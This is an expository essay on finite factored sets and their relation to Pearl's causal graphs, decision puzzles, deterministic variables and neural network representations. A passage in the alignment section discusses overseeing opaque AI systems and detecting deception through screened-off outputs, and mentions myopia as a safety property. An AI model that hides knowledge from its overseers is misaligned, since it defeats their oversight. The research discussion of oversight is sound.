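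Such an agent can safely decide as though the event will happen, because its choice cannot affect the event and makes no difference if the event doesn't happen. For example, an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella if it rains can assume it will rain, because the decision does not affect the weather and has no effect on a sunny day.

An agent that also decides what to do in sunshine observes the weather as a whole. Its choice splits into a part for rain, which observes rain, and a part for sun, which observes sun. The two yes-or-no decisions combine into four policies, which are the four rows of the Cartesian frame for an agent that sees the weather before choosing.

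Two puzzles show what the conditions exclude. In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see the money in the large box before choosing. Under the conditions, this does not count as observing that the box is full, so it does not support the argument that the player may as well take both boxes. Omega filled the large box because it expected this player to leave the other one behind on seeing the money. The player's policy is therefore in the history of the box's contents, and the choice is not orthogonal to the event. This remains true even if Omega often errs, because a factor for errors adds to that history without removing anything.

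In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The player's policy does not influence the coin, but it determines whether the player receives the $10,000 on heads, so the player cannot be said to observe tails. A player who treats tails as given will refuse to pay. With a fair coin, a policy of refusing earns nothing, while a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average.

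The definition identifies exactly what is odd about each puzzle without using probabilities, but it gives no rule for making a choice when the conditions fail.

### Counterfactuals

Another definition concerns counterfactuals. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history. Rohin Shah's newsletter gives an example with three factors: whether it rained, whether the pavement would get wet if it rained, and whether it would get wet if it did not. Rain is counterfactable because its history contains only one factor, rain itself. To find out what would have happened if it had rained, we change that factor and leave the other two alone.

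Whether the pavement is wet does not qualify, because its history contains all three factors and four of the eight possibilities have a wet pavement. "What if the pavement had been wet?" might mean that it rained, or that something else wetted the pavement on a dry day. The ambiguity is harmless if we care only about something downstream, such as whether a pedestrian slips, and how the pavement got wet makes no difference to that. The paper then calls the variable counterfactable relative to what we care about.

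In November 2022, Garrabrant used this idea to compare evidential and causal decision theory, and showed that both can be understood as ways of adding detail to an underspecified event. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would expect on learning that the action had happened. Under causal decision theory, it judges the action by what would follow from forcing it to happen. Suppose that it rains on 30 percent of days, and that the pavement gets wet on 90 percent of days with rain and 20 percent of days without. Out of 100 days, the pavement is wet on 41 on average, 27 with rain and 14 without. The evidential reading of "the pavement is wet" considers only those 41 days, so the chance of rain rises to about 66 percent. The causal reading makes the pavement wet whatever the weather, so the chance of rain stays at 30 percent.

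If every available action is counterfactable, no detail is missing and the two theories recommend the same choice. Garrabrant thought that otherwise both were usually wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players think alike, only part of one player's reasoning also takes place in the other. Garrabrant believed that finding the right details would require looking at how the agent reasons. This clarifies the problem but leaves most of the difficulty unresolved.

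One reader doubted that counterfactability could apply to real events. Nearly everything that happened on Earth until a moment ago could have influenced an event today, so a counterfactable event might have to specify almost the whole state of the world. Garrabrant answered that one can take the events before the decision as given, which shortens the histories, or use a coarser model of the world. One can also treat counterfactability as a matter of degree.

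### Subagents and the link to Cartesian frames

Garrabrant also defined a subagent, an agent that is part of a larger one, in the framework's terms. The larger agent "screens off" the subagent from the world, meaning that the subagent's choices are orthogonal to the world given the larger agent's output. For example, suppose a team deals with the outside world only through official channels. Once we know what the team has announced, learning what one member said in an internal discussion tells us nothing more about the outside world.

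The definition stays the same if we swap the member and the world, so the outside world also counts as a subagent of the team. Filan found this strange and asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would remove the symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that it could, but saw no good reason to add a restriction, since part of the aim was to avoid deciding in advance which variables are agents. Subagents in Cartesian frames lack this symmetry, and Garrabrant said the translation may lose something.

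Finite factored sets are closely related to Cartesian frames. If the two factors are "umbrella or not?" and "rain or sun?", the possibilities are the four cells of the umbrella table. A model with two factors is therefore a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment. A third factor can divide the agent in two, so that one factor represents the subagent and a pair of factors represents the whole agent.

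Factored sets handle Newcomb's problem better than the table does. Every combination of the factors' values has to be possible, so if Omega never errs, choice and prediction cannot both be factors. The modeller therefore has to include the dependence between them that the table left out.

### How researchers received it

Garrabrant published the talk on LessWrong, and the forum promoted it with a note whose writer called the framework fascinating and a substantive improvement on Pearl, to the best of their understanding. In the discussion of MIRI's talk, Ramana Kumar wrote that he was formalising the results in HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer, as he had already done for Cartesian frames. Alex Ray, another participant, said that the choice of variables had always been his biggest problem with Pearl's causal inference.

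Kumar's work addresses whether the theorems are correct, but not whether they help with agents. Shah summarised the framework favourably and compared it to deep learning, which finds useful features without a human having to list them. He also noted that no one had yet applied the framework to embedded agents, one of its original motivations.

Koen Holtman, who was studying self-reference in machine-learning agents, sympathized with the attempt to overcome blind spots in Pearl's approach. Another forum reader had thought about factored sets for a year or two but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams. This reader was not sure why, but attributed much of it to a dislike of combinatorics, and found it easier to think of factored sets as a generalization of Pearl's framework.

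Garrabrant wrote on the forum that graphs no longer feel useful once one is working inside the framework, but admitted in the interview to picturing a graph for one example of inferring time, and to finding d-separation easier to picture than conditional orthogonality. This seemed "a bad sign", though not a strong one for a framework so new.

Garrabrant also admitted to being more confused about how to define an agent because of factored sets. If agency is defined as time travel, that definition no longer works in a theory that removes the loops. Garrabrant tentatively suggested that an agent might be something for which different orderings of events conflict. For the agent, the prospect of eating comes before the drive to the shop, but physically the drive comes before the eating. The 2021 paper defines an order relative to a known event, which might make this idea precise, but Garrabrant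 called that "a vague hope".

### Relevance to AI alignment

Researchers who work on trained models seem to have published little about the framework, for or against. Filan, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, asked the most direct questions about its relevance. Garrabrant replied that even one person could hold opinions "in both directions", and sometimes felt that the work would not be useful. The argument for the work was that more practical questions kept raising the same confusions.

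Garrabrant's example was myopia, which Evan Hubinger had written about. A myopic system pursues only near-term results, which might make it safer. Garrabrant thought that defining myopia properly would require a better concept of time. Filan suggested using physical time and asking for a system that cares only about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant replied that nobody can inspect a system and tell whether it is optimizing for the next ten seconds, then conceded that the original thought had been about counterfactuals and the boundary of the agent, not time. The reply is fair, but a better definition of "before" would not solve the problem he describes, which is finding out what a system is trying to do.

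Garrabrant said the strongest case for the framework concerned concepts. Someone who studies a neural network neuron by neuron may be making the same mistake as someone who describes coloured digits as grue or bleen, because the neurons might be mixtures of more basic variables. Factored sets offer a statistical test of which variables are basic. Filan agreed that existing methods for finding meaningful combinations of neurons seemed improvised, but pointed out that inferring which concepts are good differs from inferring which concepts a system uses. Garrabrant did not expect anyone to apply the mathematics directly.

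This test would be valuable because it does not depend on a human list of concepts, but it relies on exact independences, which a network's features may not have. Even ten yes-or-no neurons have too many partitions to check one by one. Magdalena Wache, who published an illustrated introduction in December 2022, objected to a summary that presented the framework as a route to more interpretable AI. She preferred to call it a language for rethinking embedded agents and decision theory.

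In November 2022, Garrabrant also suggested using the framework to help oversee opaque AI systems. Ideally, a system's output would screen off everything that went into producing it from everything people care about, so that no important knowledge stays hidden inside. If the output does not do this, the system could add notes until it does. A reader objected that a complete record of the computation would meet this standard but be useless to anyone who could not tell which part of it revealed deception. Garrabrant agreed, and said that people's understanding of the output, rather than the output itself, has to do the screening off. The framework does not include a method for achieving that understanding.

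Later work on defining agents has mostly continued to use causal graphs. *Discovering Agents* (2022) and *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023) both link to MIRI's essay on time but define agents using causal models.

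## Factored space models and graphs with deterministic variables, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, Garrabrant and five co-authors restated finite factored sets for readers who already work with random variables and causal graphs. Matthias Georg Mayer recast the mathematics and found a more elegant proof of the main theorem. Magdalena Wache wrote most of the paper, and the other co-authors were Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell. A factored space model combines a factored set with a rule for what an observer sees, as earlier work had done. The paper replaces the 2021 paper's term "orthogonal" with "structurally independent". It says little about agents and argues mainly that causal graphs cannot properly represent deterministic variables.

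### The mean of a list

In the central example, X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is the mean plus independent noise. For a small version, suppose two thermometers each read 10 or 20 degrees, and a faulty display shows either their mean or one degree more. Then X is the pair of readings, Y is their mean (10, 15 or 20), and Z is the displayed number.

If we know that the mean is 15, we cannot learn from the display which thermometer read 20, so X and Z are independent given Y. If we know both readings, we already know the mean, so Y and Z are independent given X. As with the amount of rain and whether it rained, a faithful graph then cannot have an arrow between Z and either X or Y, so the display is left unconnected even though it depends on the temperature.

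Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem to the intersection axiom. Under this axiom, if X doesn't help predict Z once we know Y, and Y doesn't help once we know X, then X and Y together don't help predict Z. D-separation always obeys the axiom. Probabilities obey it if every combination of values is possible, but they can violate it when one variable determines another. For example, once we know a temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit doesn't help us predict ice cream sales any better, and vice versa, yet either one helps on its own.

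Orthogonality does not obey the axiom, so a factored space can represent the example. The space's factors are the two readings and the display's error. Given a mean of 15, the history of X contains both readings and the history of Z contains only the error, so X and Z are orthogonal. Given X, the mean cannot vary, so the mean's history is empty and overlaps with no other history. When nothing is given, the history of Z contains all three factors and overlaps with the histories of X and the mean.

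However, the framework does not place the mean strictly after the readings, because X and Y have the same history and so each is before the other. Only a single reading is strictly before the mean.

Orthogonality also differs from ordinary independence in that two variables that are each orthogonal to a third must be jointly orthogonal to it. The same is true of d-separation, so neither relation can represent what happens when we encrypt a message by XORing it with a string of fair random bits. The encrypted text alone reveals nothing about the message, and neither does the key, but together they reveal all of it. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this limitation because orthogonality concerns shared sources of randomness, and the encrypted text is computed from the message. But the independence is hardly accidental, since the encryption is designed to produce it. The same difficulty arose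 earlier with fair coins.

### The theorem and the conversion from graphs

The paper's main theorem restates the fundamental theorem of 2021, that variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. It applies to the nodes of a graph and also to functions of those nodes, such as the sum of two of them, whereas the classical theorem about d-separation applies only to the nodes.

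Garrabrant and colleagues add that if an independence holds under every sufficiently small adjustment to the factors' probabilities, it holds for all probabilities. This is because an independence amounts to a polynomial being zero, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. Some tiny adjustment therefore always breaks an accidental independence, like the earlier one between season and wet pavement.

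To derive the classical theorem from the new one, the paper converts any causal graph into a factored space. Each node gets one factor for every combination of its parents' values, and that factor records what the node would do in that situation. The wet pavement, whose parents are rain and sprinkler, gets four factors: whether it would be wet with both, with only rain, with only the sprinkler, and with neither. If every variable in the pavement graph has two values, the numbers are:

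| Node | Its own factors | Factors in its history |
|---|---|---|
| Season | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | 2 | 3 |
| Sprinkler | 2 | 3 |
| Wet pavement | 4 | 9 |
| Slippery pavement | 2 | 11 |

One node is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it is strictly before the other in the factored space. For example, the season's history lies inside rain's, which lies inside the pavement's. Rain and sprinkler share the season factor, so they are not orthogonal. But given that the season is wet, rain depends only on the factor "would it rain in a wet season?" and the sprinkler only on its own corresponding factor, so they are orthogonal, as d-separation requires. The paper proves that orthogonality and d-separation agree for all sets of nodes in any graph.

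The conversion greatly increases the number of possibilities. The pavement graph has 32 joint outcomes, while its factored space has 11 factors and 2,048 possibilities. A node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k factors, so ten parents require 1,024. That node alone contributes 2^1,024 possibilities, a number with 309 digits. A full probability table for the same node also has 1,024 entries, and a modeller who builds the factored space directly can often use fewer factors. If the node is the XOR of its ten parents and one noise bit, that bit is the only extra factor it needs.

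We could also give the node a single factor whose value is its entire rule for responding to its parents. The factored space would then closely resemble something Pearl already had.

### How much Pearl's models already contained

In Pearl's structural models, an equation gives each variable as a function of its parents and of background variables outside the model. If the equations contain no loops, we can substitute them into one another until every variable is a function of background variables alone. Researchers commonly assume that the background variables are independent. In *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, Mooij (2026) also assumes that every combination of their values is possible, which is the defining property of factors. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the analogy between background variables and factors. By this analogy, a variable's history looks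 much like the set of background variables upstream of it.

A variable's history can leave out some of its ancestors in the graph when influences cancel. Let U₁ and U₂ be background coins, let A = U₁ XOR U₂, and let B = A XOR U₂. Both coins are upstream of B in the graph, but the two uses of U₂ cancel, so B always equals U₁. Its history therefore contains only U₁, which is a more accurate account of what B depends on. But the structural model also implies that if somebody forces A to be 0, B will equal U₂. The factored set can't express the effect of this intervention, because in it B and U₁ are the same variable.

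Explaining independence without probabilities is not new either. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) characterizes d-separation by a procedure of changes and repairs. Each node has its own error term. To test whether u and v are separated given Z, the procedure changes u by altering only error terms that can reach u without passing through Z. If this disturbs Z, the procedure restores it by adjusting error terms that feed into the disturbed variables. The nodes are separated if v never changes, whatever functions the nodes compute. For example, if w = u XOR v and w must stay at 1, changing u from 0 to 1 may force a change in v, so u and v are not separated given w. The proof checker Rocq has verified that this criterion always agrees with d-separation. But because the criterion considers every possible function, it does not use the fact that a particular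 variable is a mean or a copy.

The new parts of the factored-set approach seem to be the history given an event and a test of independence that applies to any function of the variables, though even these have a predecessor.

### D-separation with a capital D

In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl published D-separation, a version of d-separation for graphs with deterministic nodes. If we know the values of all of a deterministic node's parents, we also know the node's value. According to Mooij, D-separation is equivalent to adding every node whose value follows in this way to the set of known nodes, and then applying ordinary d-separation. Mooij credits the AI system Claude Code with noticing this equivalence.

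The 2024 paper asserts that D-separation still fails on the mean example, but does not work through the steps. Under Mooij's definition it succeeds. The graph is:

readings → mean → display ← error

If we know the readings, the mean is known too. A path that starts at a known node counts as blocked, so the mean and the display are separated given the readings. If we know only the mean, it blocks the path from the readings to the display. If we know none of these values, that path is open. All three results are correct. Garrabrant and colleagues may have had in mind a version in which only a path's intermediate nodes can block it, which would leave the arrow from the mean to the display open. But Mooij attributes the endpoint rule to the 1990 paper, so the mean example does not seem to show a weakness of D-separation.

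A harder case uses two coins. Let X be the pair of results, W the first result and Z the second. W and Z are independent, and they remain independent once we know X, because X determines both. The graph W ← X → Z does not imply the first independence, since the path is open until we know X. The graph W → X ← Z does not imply the second, since learning a common effect opens the path. D-separation does not fix the second graph, because it accounts for causes determining their effects but not for X also determining its causes.

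Adding the coins themselves as nodes repairs this:

first coin → W
second coin → Z

No path connects W and Z, and "knowing X" now means knowing both coins. This works only if X has no node of its own. If we add a node for X below the coins, a path between W and Z opens again when we learn X.

Such a repair is not always possible. Suppose a referee tosses four coins in secret. If the fourth lands heads, the referee announces whether the first and second coins match, and otherwise whether the second and third match, naming the pair in either case. The first and third coins remain independent whatever the referee announces and whatever the coins' biases. Orthogonality correctly implies this independence, because the histories of the first and third coins never overlap. After an announcement about the first pair, the first coin's history contains the first and second coins, and the third coin's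 history contains only the third. After an announcement about the other pair, the first coin's history contains only the first coin, and the third coin's history contains the second and third.

A graph with the four coins as root nodes cannot represent this, even if we split the announcement into several nodes. The graph needs an open path between the first two coins because some announcements make them dependent, and it needs another between the second and third for the same reason. No arrow enters the second coin and the announcement does not reveal it, so the two paths join into an open path from the first coin to the third. The graph therefore does not show that the first and third coins are independent.

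One could draw a correct graph for each of the two kinds of announcement. So factored sets do have an advantage over D-separation, but it is narrower than the 2024 paper suggests. It applies when the pattern of dependence changes with the value we observe, which does not happen with a mean.

Deterministic variables still limit other work on graphs. In *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025) study when two causal graphs can be distinguished using data. They could apply existing rules about graphs with hidden causes only where no observed variable has to be a deterministic function of the others.

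### Levels of detail and loops

Another way to avoid putting a thing and its summary in one graph is to give each its own model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for neural networks. In the thermometer example, the detailed model would contain both readings, the simple model would replace them with their mean, and a map would link each pair of readings to its mean. The simple model is a correct abstraction if corresponding interventions have the same effects in both models. For example, forcing the readings to 10 and 20 in the detailed model must affect the display exactly as forcing the mean to 15 does in the simple model.

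In a neural network, the detailed model is the network itself and the simple one is an algorithm that a researcher thinks the network implements. To test this, the researcher records the value of an internal feature while the network processes one input, inserts that value while the network processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe many existing interpretability methods in these terms, including sparse autoencoders, which search for meaningful combinations of neurons. Their theory leaves out probability because the networks they study are deterministic.

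Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this approach needs separate models because no single graph can be faithful to both levels. They prefer one model, partly because a system that reasons about itself may have no clearly separate levels. Their example is a language model whose summaries of its own thoughts influence those thoughts. They also mention an interest in interpretability but do not develop it. Causal abstraction has a large practical advantage for interpretability because researchers can measure and change every number inside a network exactly. Garrabrant's 2021 complaint about missing tools was limited to cases without interventional data, so it does not apply to neural networks.

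Causal abstraction also differs from Garrabrant's approach in allowing loops. Geiger and colleagues point out that simplifying a model often creates loops even when the detailed model has none. In their example, the simplified model of a sorting algorithm is a set of equations with a loop, and every sorted list is a solution. Garrabrant has a similar suspicion about the loops in models of agents, but removes them by separating a thing from its coarser copy.

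Richardson, Peters and Halpern (2025), in *Qualitative Mechanism Independence*, allow both loops and deterministic variables. They replace the arrows of a graph with mechanisms, each of which produces one or more variables from others and its own independent noise. To say that X determines Y in an ordinary causal graph, one adds a second mechanism from X to Y. Because the two mechanisms have independent noise but must always produce the same value of Y, Y cannot vary once X is fixed.

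Loops of this kind still rule out some probability distributions. Suppose three variables form a ring, and each depends only on the previous one and its own noise. Richardson and colleagues prove that the three variables cannot be two independent fair bits and their XOR. But they have no efficient general method for deciding whether a given distribution fits a given set of mechanisms.

For Mooij, loops come from physical systems that have settled into equilibrium. In a bathtub with the tap running, the water rises until it drains as fast as it arrives. One can fix the depth by sealing a completely full tub at the desired height, and the outflow then still equals the inflow. One can also cut the tub down so that it overflows, and the flow through the drain then depends on the depth and the size of the drain. "Set the depth to 30 centimetres" is therefore ambiguous, so Mooij's models require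 specifying which equation the intervention replaces. A factored set could distinguish the two interventions only if its factors already included the sealing and the cutting, as with the disconnected siren in the earlier example.

### Factored representations in neural networks

Garrabrant's strongest argument for the framework was that it might identify the basic variables inside a neural network. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. They combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols. Nothing in the training data indicated that a symbol had five parts.

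A network that tracked all combinations of the hidden processes would need 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity, compared with the 135 that tracking all combinations would have required. The directions for different processes were also roughly at right angles, which is what "orthogonal" means in that paper, where the term is unrelated to histories.

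Shai and colleagues then replaced some symbols with random ones. This noise links what an observer should believe about the different processes, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions at first, and used more only later in training. With little noise, they kept the processes nearly separate throughout. This suggests that a network may separate its variables even when they are only approximately independent, which matters for Garrabrant's proposal because a test that relies on exact independence could miss such variables.

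Shai and colleagues did not use such a test in the experiment; they built the five processes themselves and knew what to look for. They write that new tools will be needed to find these directions without that knowledge, and Garrabrant hoped to address this problem. The 2024 paper does not supply such a tool, as it contains no experiments and no method for finding a factored space from data.

Shai and colleagues do not cite Garrabrant's work, and neither do Mooij, Zhang and colleagues, or Richardson and colleagues, although the last three papers deal with determinism or independence in causal models. Four papers are too few to establish that nobody outside agent foundations uses the framework, but one might have expected to find it in these. There has been at least some contact, since Richardson and colleagues thank Mayer for catching several low-level problems in their presentation.
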